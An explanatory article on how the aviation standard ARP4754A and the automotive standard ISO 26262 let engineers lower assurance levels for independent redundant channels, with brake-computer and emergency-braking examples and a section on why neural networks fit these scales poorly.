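# Lower assurance levels through independent channels: ARP4754A, ISO 26262 and neural networks in nuclear warning

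## What is an assurance level, and why might a second channel lower it?

An assurance level sets how rigorously engineers must develop part of a safety-critical system. It depends mainly on how bad the effects of a mistake in that part would be, so software that could bring down an aircraft needs far more checking than software that plays films to the passengers. Aviation has five levels, from A (the strictest) to E. The car industry has four, from D (the strictest) to A, with ordinary quality management below them. A channel is a path from input to output that performs or checks a function. In both industries, if two independent channels share a critical function, engineers may develop one or both of them to a lower level than a single channel would need. This interests people who want to use neural networks in critical roles such as nuclear warning, because it is hard to develop neural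 networks to the higher levels.

In the simplest braking system for an airliner, one computer reads the brake pedals and wheel speeds, works out how much pressure each brake needs and opens the valves. If it gives no pressure after touchdown on a short runway, the aircraft runs off the end at speed. If safety assessors therefore class a total loss of braking as catastrophic, the computer's software has to meet the highest assurance level. A second design adds a backup computer, developed by a different team, with its own sensors, power supply and valves. The backup applies the brakes when the main computer does not, so the aircraft overruns only if both computers fail on the same landing. How carefully must engineers develop each computer in this design?

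(A real airliner could not have the one-channel design. US rules limit the effect of any single failure in the brake system to a doubling of the braking distance, as the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, explains in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).)

### Random faults and development errors

The brake computer could fail in two ways. The first is a random hardware fault, such as a stuck valve or a burnt-out chip. Manufacturers know roughly how often these faults occur, so engineers can calculate with the rates. If a valve sticks once in 100,000 flight hours, and a backup valve sticks equally often for unrelated reasons, the chance that both stick within the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion. This calculation assumes that someone notices when one valve sticks. If a stuck valve can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already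 failed when the other one sticks rises towards one in a hundred, and the combined figure rises towards 10⁻⁷ per hour. Where designers cannot practically remove a hidden failure of this kind, the FAA accepts a limit on how long it can last. The failure rate multiplied by the undetected time should not exceed 1/1000, which for this valve means a check every 100 hours.

The other possibility is a mistake in the design. For example, the engineers might have taken spinning wheels as proof that the aircraft had landed, but on a flooded runway the wheels slide without turning. *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), uses the aviation standard's definition of a development error as a "mistake in requirements, design, or implementation". Such an error is in every copy of the software from the first day and gives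 the same wrong answer whenever the same conditions recur, so a second computer running the same program would fail at the same moment.

Testing cannot supply the missing failure rate either. US guidance sets the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure condition, meaning a harmful state of the whole aircraft, at about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. If failures arrived at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours would be e^(−λT), so showing with 95% confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹ would take about three billion hours without a failure. One test rig would need about 340,000 years, and the hours would count only if the test conditions matched real flying. In a NASA survey, *Overview of Design, Lifecycle, and Safety for Computer-Based Systems*, Torres-Pomales (2015) likewise concludes that testing and statistics cannot feasibly quantify software reliability at the levels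 that safety-critical uses need. Engineers can test a simple device exhaustively, but the FAA observes that they may be unable even to list all the possible states of a complex one.

Regulators therefore manage development errors through the development process. European rules for large aircraft adopted this idea in 2003 under the name development assurance. It means planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors. An assurance level sets how much of this work a part needs. It is not a failure probability, so level A does not imply that a program will fail less than once in a billion hours. Torres-Pomales adds that industry, academics and regulators accept that process alone may not be enough to show that a system is safe.

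### The aviation scale

Aviation assessors first consider how a failure condition would affect the aircraft, its crew and other people. The FAA has five classes of severity, and *DesCert* (2022), a study of software certification, matches each class to the letter of an assurance level. The table also gives the number of objectives that software developers must satisfy at each level, taken from *Beyond Tradition* (2023), a study of development methods for aerospace software. An objective is one thing the developers must demonstrate, for example that the software requirements comply with the system requirements.

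| Level | Failure condition and its effects | Acceptable probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude | Software objectives (of which verification) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | 71 (43) |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ or less | 69 (41) |
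| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | 62 (34) |
| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation needed | 26 (9) |
| E | No safety effect | No requirement | None |

Engineers check the probability of a failure condition using rates for random hardware faults. They have no such rates for development errors, so they deal with those by meeting the objectives.

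Three documents set out most of the system. ARP4754A, *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems*, covers the aircraft and its systems. SAE International, an engineering society, published it in 2010, and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, issued the equivalent text as ED-79A. Under ARP4754A, each function receives a function development assurance level (FDAL), and each piece of hardware or software that implements it receives an item development assurance level (IDAL). Developers then use DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware, both from the US standards body RTCA. SAE and EUROCAE published revision B of the system-level guidelines in December 2023, and EASA now recognises that version.

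None of these documents is law. The law states the required result, for example that no single failure may be catastrophic, and regulators name the standards as one acceptable way to show it. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* allows a manufacturer to propose another method, but the method must give an equivalent level of software safety and the agency must approve it. In practice most of the industry follows the standards, as do some military regulators. Australia's defence aviation authority, DASA, for example, sets levels by the worst credible failure condition and points developers to ARP4754A.

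### What the extra rigour consists of

*Explicate ’78*, by the NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018), reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C one level at a time. By its account, developers at level D show that the software's high-level requirements properly reflect what the system needs, and that the finished program meets those requirements and copes with abnormal inputs. At level C they must also write low-level requirements, check the source code against them and show that their tests have run every statement in the code. Level B is the first to require that some checks be made "with independence", which *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes as a separation between the development team and the assurance team. This applies to ten checks, including whether the source code complies with the low-level requirements. Level A extends the independent checking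 and requires the most thorough test coverage.

Coverage measures how much of the program the tests have exercised. Suppose the brake software contains the rule "apply pressure if the aircraft is on the ground and either the pedal is down or automatic braking is on". Level C requires statement coverage, which needs only one test in which the rule fires. Level B requires decision coverage, which also needs a test in which the rule does not fire. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) defines this as requiring each condition to take both values, with the switch changing the outcome. For the brake rule, four tests out of eight possible combinations achieve this. A single test can miss an error such as writing "and" in place of "or", but these four will catch it.

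A designer avoids many more objectives by justifying level D instead of C than by justifying B instead of A. Moving from A to B removes only two objectives, one of which is MC/DC, and drops the independence requirement for some of the remaining checks. Moving from C to D removes 36, including all those on low-level requirements and structural coverage.

It is harder to say how much safety each step between levels adds. Holloway and Graydon repeatedly found that neither DO-178C nor its supporting document explains why a given set of objectives is sufficient for its level. The levels rest on the accumulated judgement of the engineers who wrote them. That judgement may well be sound, but nothing supports a claim that one level is a specific number of times safer than another.

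### The automotive scale

ISO 26262, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It was first published in 2011, with a second edition in 2018. It covers both random hardware faults and systematic failures, its term for failures caused by development errors. Its legal position is looser than that of the aviation documents. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that a new vehicle model must meet national and international rules before it goes on sale, but car equipment is not certified separately and manufacturers adopt ISO 26262 voluntarily.

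ISO 26262 calls its grades automotive safety integrity levels, or ASILs. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, injuries that are probably fatal or leave survival uncertain. Exposure runs from E1, a driving situation that very rarely arises, to E4, one that is common. Controllability runs from C1, where nearly any driver could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than nine drivers in ten usually could. The standard looks up the grade in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives QM, which means ordinary quality management is enough. Sudden loss of all braking in normal traffic might rate S3, E4 and C3, which makes ASIL D. If the same loss could happen only in a situation rated E2, the total would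 fall to 8 and the grade to ASIL B.

Aviation assessors consider the phase of flight and the weather when they judge severity. Unlike the automotive scale, the aviation scale does not separately lower the level because the operator could avoid harm or because the situation is rare. Level A is the strictest level in aviation, while ASIL A is the least strict of the four automotive grades.

### The argument for lower levels

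In the example of the two brake computers, p₁ is the chance that a development error makes the main computer fail on a given landing, and p₂ is the same chance for the backup. The aircraft overruns only if both fail together, and the probability of that is p₁ multiplied by the chance that the backup fails given that the main computer has failed. If the failures are independent, this second factor is p₂. With a chance of one in a thousand for each computer, the pair then fails once in a million landings. Two such channels do as well as one channel a thousand times better, so we can accept more doubt about how each was developed.

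Nobody can measure p₁ or p₂, for the reasons given above, so the standards use grades to express the reasoning instead. Delseny and colleagues describe how aviation assessors set a level based on the severity of the failure condition and the protection the architecture provides. ARP4754A has a table for allocating levels, and ISO 26262 lists the permitted pairs of ASILs.

The argument applies to one failure condition at a time. If either computer can apply the brakes alone, a loss of braking takes two errors, but full braking during take-off takes only one. If both computers must agree before the brakes are applied, unwanted braking takes two errors, but a single error is enough to lose the brakes. A monitor is a channel that checks another channel's inputs or outputs and can block or replace them. It raises the same problem, because a faulty monitor may block a correct command. In nuclear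 warning, the two corresponding failure conditions are a false warning and a missed one.

The benefit of a backup depends on the two computers failing independently. Suppose the backup fails on half of the landings where the main computer fails, because both teams made the same mistaken assumption about spinning wheels. The pair then fails once in 2,000 landings instead of once in a million, so adding the backup has only halved the risk. Failures that share a cause in this way are called common-cause failures. In a cascading failure, the main computer's failure brings down the backup, for example by flooding a data link that both use. Engineers call both kinds dependent failures. EASA warns that aircraft systems are becoming more tightly integrated, which increases the potential for both.

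FAA guidance treats several failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they neither depend on each other nor share a cause. If the builders of the brake system cannot show that their two computers fail independently, losing both counts as a single failure, and the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic applies.

### Why neural networks fit the scales badly

A neural network is a program that passes its input, such as the pixels of a camera image, through layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed curve to the total. Programmers write the arithmetic, but a training procedure sets the weights, adjusting them until the outputs match a large collection of examples. Most of the network's behaviour therefore comes from data. Conventional logic is software or hardware that engineers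 write from requirements, with explicit instructions and no learned parameters. DO-178C assumes conventional logic, and it requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, to the tests of that code and to the test results. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) points out that a network often has millions of parameters, that none of them derives from a requirement, and that nobody can trace the effect of a single one on the output. Test coverage also shows little about a network, because almost any image runs the same lines of multiplication and addition. One test can therefore cover nearly all the code and reveal very little about how the network will treat the next image. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) reports that the developers of an airport sign reader left structural coverage of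 the source code out of their work because they considered it unrepresentative.

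## How does ARP4754A assign levels to independent parts of a function?

Under ARP4754A, safety assessors take each of an aircraft's failure conditions and list the combinations of parts that could cause it by malfunctioning. They then decide which of those parts are independent and look up the permitted levels in a table. Most parts contribute to several failure conditions, and each part gets the highest level any of them requires. For a catastrophic failure condition, two independent parts at level B can replace one at level A, although the work of integrating them must still meet level A.

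The first edition of ARP4754, from 1996, already let engineers apply less rigour to an item if a safety analysis showed that the architecture would contain its errors. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (Beland, 2008), presented at an FAA conference, describes how a joint SAE and EUROCAE effort was rewriting those rules. Manufacturers had not always based their levels on a rigorous safety analysis, had often linked levels to probabilities improperly, and had found it hard to distinguish independence from dissimilarity.

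Beland, an engineer at Boeing, was presenting a draft that used older names for FDAL and IDAL. The avionics manufacturer Thales later confirmed, in comments to the European regulator (EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07*, 2017), that the published standard accepts combinations such as A, C, C and B, B, C, C for a catastrophic failure condition. Both combinations fit the draft table.

### Functional failure sets

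Assessors start with a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways each function could fail and how bad the effects would be. They assign each aircraft-level function an FDAL based directly on the worst effect its failure could have.

They then find the functional failure sets for each failure condition. A functional failure set is one or more members whose faulty behaviour leads to that failure condition, and this behaviour may come from a random failure or a development error. A member can be a function, part of a function, or a piece of hardware or software, and one set can include members from different systems.

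In the brake system with two computers, the aircraft loses all braking if both computers fail, so they form a set. If both also relied on one program to process the wheel-speed signals, an error in that program could disable both computers, so the program would form a second set by itself. If loss of braking is catastrophic, the program would need level A, no matter how independent the computers were.

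The table below gives Beland's rules for each class of failure condition.

| Failure condition | One member, or members that are not independent | Independent members, option 1 | Independent members, option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A for one, the others no lower than C | B for two, the others no lower than C |
| Hazardous | B | B for one, the others no lower than D | C for two, the others no lower than D |
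| Major | C | C for one, the others by their own effects | D for two, the others by their own effects |
| Minor | D | D for one, the others by their own effects | Each by its own effects |
| No safety effect | E | E | E |

A member's "own effects" are the worst that an error in that member could cause without any other failure, across all the failure conditions it contributes to. No member may have a level below the one that matches these effects. The top two rows also set a fixed minimum. For instance, if losing a third brake computer had only minor effects, its own effects would match level D, but as a member of a catastrophic set it would still need at least level C.

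Splitting a function between two channels does not usually reduce the total amount of work. A single program at level A has 71 DO-178C objectives, while a pair at levels A and C has 133 in total and a pair at level B has 138. These totals are only a rough guide, because some objectives take far more effort than others. Splitting therefore probably helps mainly when the aircraft needs a second channel anyway to survive random hardware faults, or when one of the channels cannot reach level A.

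If one member is much more likely to be working than another, Beland says the higher level should generally go to the more available one. This makes sense because when a backup computer is out of service, the aircraft depends entirely on the main computer.

### Functional independence and item development independence

Two kinds of independence affect the assigned levels. Functional independence means the members perform different functions and have different requirements. It protects against a mistake in a shared requirement and against two teams misreading that requirement in the same way. Item development independence, which the draft called design independence, means the items have different designs. It protects against errors in the hardware or software design, the programming language and the design tools.

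An airliner can slow down on the ground with its wheel brakes or with reverse thrust from its engines. Suppose, for simplicity, that either one could stop the aircraft. If the braking requirements contained the mistake about spinning wheels, reverse thrust would still work on a flooded runway, unless its own requirements repeated the mistake. Two brake computers built by separate teams from the same braking requirements would not help, because both teams would have implemented the mistake.

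Physical separation does not affect the levels, because installing identical computers in different parts of the aircraft can protect against a fire in one of them but not against development errors. Process independence, which means having different people develop and check an item, does not affect the levels either. EASA considers it necessary for functions at levels A and B, so it is not a reason to lower those levels.

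Members can have one kind of independence without the other. For a catastrophic failure condition, the four combinations work out as follows.

| Independence | Example | Levels of the functions (FDAL) | Levels of the items (IDAL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Two copies of one brake computer | A | A |
| Item development only | Two different brake computers built from one set of requirements | A | A and at least C, or B and B |
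| Functional only | Wheel braking and reverse thrust controlled by the same computer | A and at least C, or B and B | A for the shared computer |
| Both | Wheel braking and reverse thrust controlled by different computers | A and at least C, or B and B | A and at least C, or B and B, after a cross-check |

Functional independence alone may not justify the assigned levels when two functions share a computer. Engineers have to show that partitioning prevents a fault in one program from disturbing the other. If they cannot, they may have to reconsider the levels of the functions too. Beland also advises care when independent functions share commercial computers, networks or interfaces that need level A.

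The cross-check in the last row is necessary because an error in one function's requirements can combine with an error in the other's software. Suppose assessors assign level A to the braking requirements and the reverse thrust software, and level C to the braking software and the reverse thrust requirements. The two functions then have levels A and C, as the table allows, and so do the two items. However, an error in the braking software and an error in the reverse thrust requirements would together leave the aircraft unable to stop, and engineers would have developed both that software and those requirements at only level C. Assigning level A to all of braking and level C to all of reverse thrust prevents this, because any pair of errors that affects both functions then includes one at level A.

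Manufacturers have to justify any independence they claim, which includes looking for causes that could make both members fail. After choosing the items, they check the whole system again. For example, two functions with different requirements may turn out to use the same processor, and may then no longer be functionally independent.

### Limits on lowering the levels

Someone still has to specify the function as a whole, join its parts together and show that they work as intended. This integration work must meet level A for a catastrophic failure condition and level B for a hazardous one. In the brake system, it would cover the rule for when the backup computer takes over. If that rule were wrong, the backup might never apply the brakes, even if its own software worked correctly.

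Manufacturers also cannot take repeated credit for the same kind of split. Suppose a catastrophic set has two members at level B, and one of them consists of two independent parts. Level B is the usual level for a hazardous failure condition, so an engineer might turn to the hazardous row and give each part level C. Doing the same to the other member would produce four parts at level C. Further splits could bring in level D, and Beland mentions four level D items supporting a level A function as a result to avoid. The slides call this reasoning "DALgebra".

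The standard prevents this by requiring every split to follow the row for the original failure condition. However many independent parts there are, a catastrophic set must contain either one at level A or two at level B, and none below C. If one of two level B parts is split, the resulting three parts could therefore have levels B, B and C, but not B, C and C.

Assurance levels are not failure probabilities, so engineers cannot multiply them to justify repeated splitting. One commenter in EASA's 2016 consultation called equating the two "theoretically and practically incorrect" and reported having had to talk people out of it many times.

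A catastrophic set may have a single member at level A, but regulators can then ask the manufacturer to show that its development work is rigorous enough to rely on by itself. This is reasonable, because no other part would limit the effects of an error that the developers had missed.

Simple parts such as relays, valves and basic logic devices can count as level A without the full process. Engineers must first validate the part's requirements, then test or analyse the part completely for the relevant failure conditions. GE Aviation worried that regulators would start applying development assurance to simple mechanical systems, where traditional methods had worked well. In reply, EASA confirmed that the published standard treats fully tested and analysed parts as equivalent to IDAL A.

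Aviation assessors do not normally lower a level because a situation is rare, but Beland describes an exception for functions that protect against an outside threat such as fire or windshear. The level of such a function depends partly on how likely the threat is. The exception does not cover operations the crew plan in advance, such as automatic landings. Levels can also vary with the type of aircraft. For vertical take-off aircraft, EASA may accept level A, B or C for a function that contributes to a catastrophic failure condition, depending on the aircraft's category.

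Under the FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), which recognises ARP4754A, the manufacturer proposes the levels in its certification plan, explains the reasons for them and needs the agency's agreement. Where other FAA guidance sets a level for a particular kind of system, that level takes precedence over the table. In its *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026), the FAA also asks to be told about any project that would use level C flight management software for hazardous operations, such as certain satellite-guided approaches.

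### A worked example with brake computers

SAE International's *Contiguous Aircraft/System Development Process Example* (AIR6110) applies ARP4754A to one function of an imaginary airliner, "Decelerate Aircraft On Ground", and follows it down to the braking system's control unit. The much simpler example here uses the two brake computers from earlier. Its severity classes and levels are illustrative and do not come from SAE.

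Separate teams built the two computers to different designs but from the same braking requirements. The computers therefore have item development independence but not functional independence. The braking function keeps FDAL A, so the engineers must write and check the requirements to that level. They can choose the two computers' levels from the options in the table.

| Failure condition | Class | Functional failure sets | Levels required |
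|---|---|---|---|
| No braking after landing | Catastrophic | Main and backup together | A and at least C, or B and B |
| Full braking during take-off | Hazardous | Main alone; backup alone | B for each |
| Main computer lost, backup takes over | Minor | Main alone | D |

If the assessors considered only the loss of braking, they could choose level A for the main computer and level C for the backup. However, either computer alone could apply the brakes by mistake during take-off, so each needs at least level B. That leaves level A for one computer and level B for the other, or level B for both. The manufacturer would presumably choose level B for both.

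Now suppose that full braking during take-off is catastrophic too. Either computer can cause it alone, so both need level A, and using two computers has not lowered either level. The design is also illegal, because a random fault in one computer could by itself cause a catastrophe.

The designers could respond by giving each computer an interlock, a separate device that cuts off brake pressure while the engines are at take-off power. Unwanted braking would then occur only if a computer wrongly applied the brakes and its interlock failed to stop it. But a faulty interlock could also cut off the pressure after landing. The aircraft would therefore have no brakes if either the main computer or its interlock failed and either the backup computer or its interlock also failed.

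This gives two sets for unwanted braking and four for loss of braking. Together, the six sets cover every possible pair of the four parts. Each pair needs either one part at level A or both at level B. If any one part were at level C, the other three would have to be at level A. Otherwise, all four parts can be at level B, provided they are all independent of each other.

Four different designs would be expensive, so the designers might use the same interlock design twice. A single error in that design could then cut off the pressure from both computers, so the interlock needs level A. The two computers can stay at level B. This may be a good arrangement if the interlock is simple enough to test completely, because it can then count as level A without the full process. The two physical copies still protect against a random fault in either one.

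A real aircraft has far more parts and failure conditions, so choosing levels by hand is difficult. In *DALculus*, Bieber, Delmas and Seguin turned the allocation rules of ARP4754A into a formal theory and built a tool that helps safety specialists check a set of levels or find a better one.

### Disagreements over the rules

According to Beland, the certification authorities' software team objected to the draft, saying that two level B parts do not easily make a level A function. The drafters replied that they had not meant otherwise, since the manufacturer would still have to develop and integrate the system and aircraft functions at level A even if each item needed only level B.

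The drafters also denied endorsing multi-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope of making different mistakes. This denial is a little hard to reconcile with the table, which lets two different programs written from the same requirements have level B. They may have meant that they permitted the method without recommending it. Its value depends on how often separate teams make the same mistakes, which has to be measured by experiment.

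A second disagreement began in 2016, when EASA proposed changes to its guidance on the safety of large aeroplanes. The proposal matched each class of failure condition directly to a level, for example catastrophic to level A, and treated these levels as part of the safety objectives that a manufacturer must meet. Airbus objected that assigning levels had never been a safety objective. Thales added that a level belongs to a function or an item and depends on all the failure conditions to which that function or item contributes. Readers who saw level A next to "catastrophic" might conclude that combinations such as A, C, C were no longer acceptable.

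EASA maintained that, for development errors, the objective that a failure be extremely improbable must be translated into a degree of confidence in the development process, such as level A. But it withdrew the text because several companies considered it controversial, and accepted wording from Airbus and Thales under which manufacturers can take credit for system architecture, such as functional or item development independence, when they assign levels.

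The companies therefore got the flexibility they wanted, and their concern about misreading was fair. But EASA's argument still matters for the combinations themselves. If a catastrophic failure condition requires level A confidence, two level B channels are adequate only if their independence compensates for their lower level.

### ARP4754B and its recognition

The 2023 revision, ARP4754B, keeps the general principles for assigning levels, according to *ARP4754B Explained*, a guide from Jama Software, which sells requirements management tools. The detailed method has moved to ARP4761A (ED-135 in Europe), a companion standard on safety assessment. A manufacturer that wants lower levels for independent channels must therefore keep its evidence consistent with both documents.

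In June 2026, SAE issued AIR4757 to clarify parts of ARP4754B. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) describes its contents as recommendations, not regulatory requirements. A few days later, EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2026) announced a European counterpart, ER-035, to clarify passages that readers might misinterpret.

The FAA has not rewritten its 2011 circular, which recognises revision A by name and remains active. In newer guidance on system safety, the FAA accepts the methods of ARP4754 and ARP4761 when manufacturers apply them correctly, and tells readers to use the latest versions. The FAA list for early 2026 also states that the 2011 circular "addresses required aspects of ARP4754B", but this recognition is rather indirect because it appears in an entry about failures in highly integrated flight decks.

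EASA has recognised revision B more explicitly, under its European name ED-79B, and allows manufacturers to keep using earlier versions for existing products. However, its 2024 memorandum is not binding and offers little guidance on the detailed method for assigning levels, because that method now belongs to the safety assessment process, which the memorandum does not cover. A manufacturer planning to rely on independent channels would be wise to agree its approach with the regulator early.

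## How does ISO 26262 split a safety requirement, and where does it differ from aviation?

ISO 26262 lets engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones, usually at lower ASILs. This is commonly called decomposition. Each new requirement must achieve the safety goal by itself, and engineers must assign the two to sufficiently independent parts of the car. ISO 26262 permits looser combinations than ARP4754A does. An ASIL D channel can have a partner with no ASIL, whereas aviation requires at least level C beside level A.

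The rules are in Part 9, clause 5 of the standard. A safety goal is a top-level requirement for the whole vehicle, for example that the car must not brake hard without reason. Engineers derive more detailed requirements from it and assign them to elements, which can be systems, components, or pieces of hardware or software. They can decompose a requirement into two redundant ones at any stage, from the first safety concept down to the software (Sari and Reuss, 2019, *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*). If they cannot find sufficiently independent elements for the two requirements, both keep the ASIL of the safety goal.

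### The permitted pairs

The software company No Magic lists the pairs in the manual for its modelling tool.

| Original ASIL | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) and A(D); B(D) and B(D); D(D) and QM(D) |
| C | B(C) and A(C); C(C) and QM(C) |
| B | A(B) and A(B); B(B) and QM(B) |
| A | A(A) and QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the ASIL of the safety goal. Engineers develop an element marked B(D) under the ASIL B rules, but the element helps achieve an ASIL D goal. The bracketed letter stays the same however many times they split a requirement, and some of their obligations depend on it.

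*A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes* (Parker, Godof and colleagues, 2018) gives a quick way to check a pair of ASILs. QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, and the pair's total must at least equal the value of the original ASIL. C and A add up to 4, which is enough for ASIL D, but B and A add up to 3, which is enough for ASIL C but not D.

This addition would follow from probability theory if each step up the scale made failures rarer by the same factor and a QM element were assumed not to make them rarer, because the failure probabilities of two independent elements multiply. But no such factor is known for ASILs or for aviation's levels. *Decomposition Scheme in Automotive Hazard Analysis*, which predates ISO 26262, criticized standards for presenting ideas of this kind "without any justification".

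Engineers may split a requirement more than once. Since B(D) can become two elements at A(D), an ASIL D requirement can end up with four elements at A(D). All four would have to be sufficiently independent, and each would have to achieve the safety goal alone. Few functions in a car could meet those conditions, because manufacturers keep costs down by fitting only one of most components.

### An emergency braking example

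Automatic emergency braking slows a car when a collision seems imminent. If the system makes the car brake hard on a clear motorway, the car behind may run into it. Suppose the engineers rate this hazard S3, E4 and C3, which makes it ASIL D, though a real manufacturer might justify lower ratings. The safety requirement is that the system must not brake hard unless an obstacle is close ahead. The safe state, which the system falls back to after a fault, is no automatic braking, because the driver can still use the brake pedal.

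In the original design, a controller reads a camera and sends commands to the brakes. The engineers add a guard, a separate device with its own radar that can block these commands. They can then write two requirements:

- The controller must not request hard braking unless an obstacle is close ahead.
- The guard must block any request for hard braking unless its radar shows an obstacle close ahead.

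Each requirement is enough by itself to prevent unwanted braking. A working guard blocks false requests from the controller, and a working controller makes no false requests for a faulty guard to let through, so unwanted braking happens only if both fail together.

With the pair D(D) and QM(D), the engineers would develop the guard to ASIL D and the controller under ordinary quality management. The radar would also need ASIL D, because a false radar reading would make the guard accept a false request. The controller could then be large and complicated, and the engineers could concentrate on the much simpler guard.

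With B(D) and B(D), they would develop both devices, including the camera and the radar, to ASIL B. Neither device would be as trustworthy as the ASIL D guard, so the safety of this design depends much more on whether the two fail independently.

Under either pair, the brake unit that receives the commands stays at ASIL D if a fault in it could apply the brakes without a command. The split does not help with missed braking either, because the controller or the guard alone can prevent the car from braking for a real obstacle. Missed braking might need only a low ASIL while an attentive driver is in charge, but in a driverless car it could need ASIL D, and then both devices would too.

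Favaro and Piovesan (2011), in *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*, describe a similar choice for an electric motor that must not start by mistake above a certain speed. The engineers considered running the speed check as a separate program on the main processor, but the two programs would have shared an operating system, firmware, memory and arithmetic circuits. Showing that they were independent raised too many problems, so the engineers moved the check to a simple programmable chip with its own clock and power supply, at about a tenth of the cost of a full microprocessor. The chip ran no software, so the software part of the standard did not apply to it. The check was at D(D) and the main processor at QM(D).

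Of the other two pairs, B(D) and B(D) would have needed a second full processor and deliberately different software, which Favaro and Piovesan call prohibitively expensive. For C(D) and A(D), they gave ASIL C to the main processor because the project had to reuse an older safety device that might be too simple for more complex safety functions. One might otherwise expect the simple check to take the higher level.

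Parker and colleagues disagree about the costs. They score the cost of development at 0 for QM, 10 for ASIL A, 20 for B, 40 for C and 50 for D, based on experience that the step from B to C is the most expensive. By these scores, the cheapest pair for ASIL D is B(D) and B(D), which totals 40, while each of the other pairs totals 50. The scores leave out the cost of extra hardware and of making two designs genuinely different, which probably explains the disagreement.

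An ASIL can also be lowered without decomposition. The motor in Favaro and Piovesan's example needs three precisely timed signals to turn, and a broken driver circuit could not produce them by accident. The engineers could therefore reduce that circuit to QM without adding a second channel. But adding the speed check did not lower any ASIL until they had shown independence.

### What stays at the original ASIL

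Splitting a requirement does not change the targets for random hardware faults. For an ASIL D goal, the ISO 26262 target remains fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous hardware failures per hour. According to FS Micro's *Article #56*, a processor at QM(D) has no ASIL requirements for development errors but must still meet the ASIL D hardware targets. In the braking example, these targets would cover the controller's hardware as well as the guard's.

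Engineers sometimes miscalculate the benefit of the second element by multiplying the two failure rates, λ₁ and λ₂. If each is 10⁻⁶ per hour, they get 10⁻¹². But the product is in units of per hour squared, so it is not a failure rate (sakurai, 2020, *Article #303*, FS Micro blog). The correct expression is λ₁λ₂T, where T is the lifetime of the car. With a lifetime of 10,000 hours, this gives 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the pair would just miss the target. This assumes that a fault can stay hidden for the car's whole life, so regular self-tests would lower the rate.

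Integration also stays at the original ASIL. Engineers would have to test to ASIL D whether the guard blocks the controller's commands, even if they had developed both devices to ASIL B. The same applies to confirmation measures, the reviews, audits and assessments that check the safety work. In both cars and aircraft, the evidence of independence must meet the original level too, according to *Normes pour la Sûreté de fonctionnement Logiciel et système* (Quéré and Baufreton, 2017), a comparison of standards by a working group with members from Airbus, Renault and Safran.

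### Sufficient independence and freedom from interference

ISO 26262 distinguishes sufficient independence from freedom from interference, which people often confuse. Sufficient independence means that neither common-cause failures nor cascading failures between elements can violate a safety goal. Freedom from interference is weaker because it rules out only cascading failures. The safety consultancy exida explains both using the definitions in the 2011 edition.

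Suppose the controller and the guard run on the same chip. If the controller's program overwrites the guard's memory, the result is a cascading failure. The engineers could prevent this with hardware that stops each program from writing to the other's memory. That hardware would not prevent common-cause failures, in which a single cause makes both programs fail. A drop in the supply voltage could do this, and so could a mistake in a document that both teams relied on, for example about the units of distance.

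Decomposition requires sufficient independence, because each element has to work when the other has failed. Freedom from interference is enough when elements with different ASILs share a computer but do not back each other up. For example, the guard might share its chip with a program that records data for mechanics. Nobody relies on the recorder to prevent unwanted braking, so it does not matter if a power cut stops it at the same time as the guard. The engineers only have to show that the recorder cannot make the guard fail. If they cannot show this, they must develop the recorder to the guard's ASIL.

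A cascading failure does not always violate the safety goal, which here is to avoid unwanted braking. If a fault in the controller makes the guard block all automatic braking, the failure cascades but leads to the safe state. According to exida, the clause on sharing uses "interference" more narrowly, for failures that spread from an element with a lower ASIL, or none, to one with a higher ASIL. Two elements at the same ASIL cannot interfere in this sense, but they can still lack freedom from interference under the general definition.

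### Splits that are not redundant

In *The uses and abuses of ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262*, published soon after the standard's first edition, Ward and Crozier (2012) of the British vehicle engineering company MIRA criticised how the industry used the method. They preferred the name "requirements decomposition", because the method is meant to split a requirement, not a piece of equipment. They wrote that people "frequently" treated lower ASILs as an objective and asked how to build an ASIL D function out of ASIL B parts, without considering whether the architecture could support it. In *Article #299*, sakurai (2020) reports that the same question was typical in Japan.

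One of their examples is a car that steers with all four wheels. The ASIL D requirement is that a failure must not leave the car without directional control. In the faulty split, the front-wheel steering gets C(D) and the rear-wheel steering gets A(D). ISO 26262 permits this pair of levels, but if the front wheels jam at full left, the rear wheels cannot keep the car on course, so the two requirements are not redundant. Both steering systems also take commands from the same electronic control unit, so they are not independent either.

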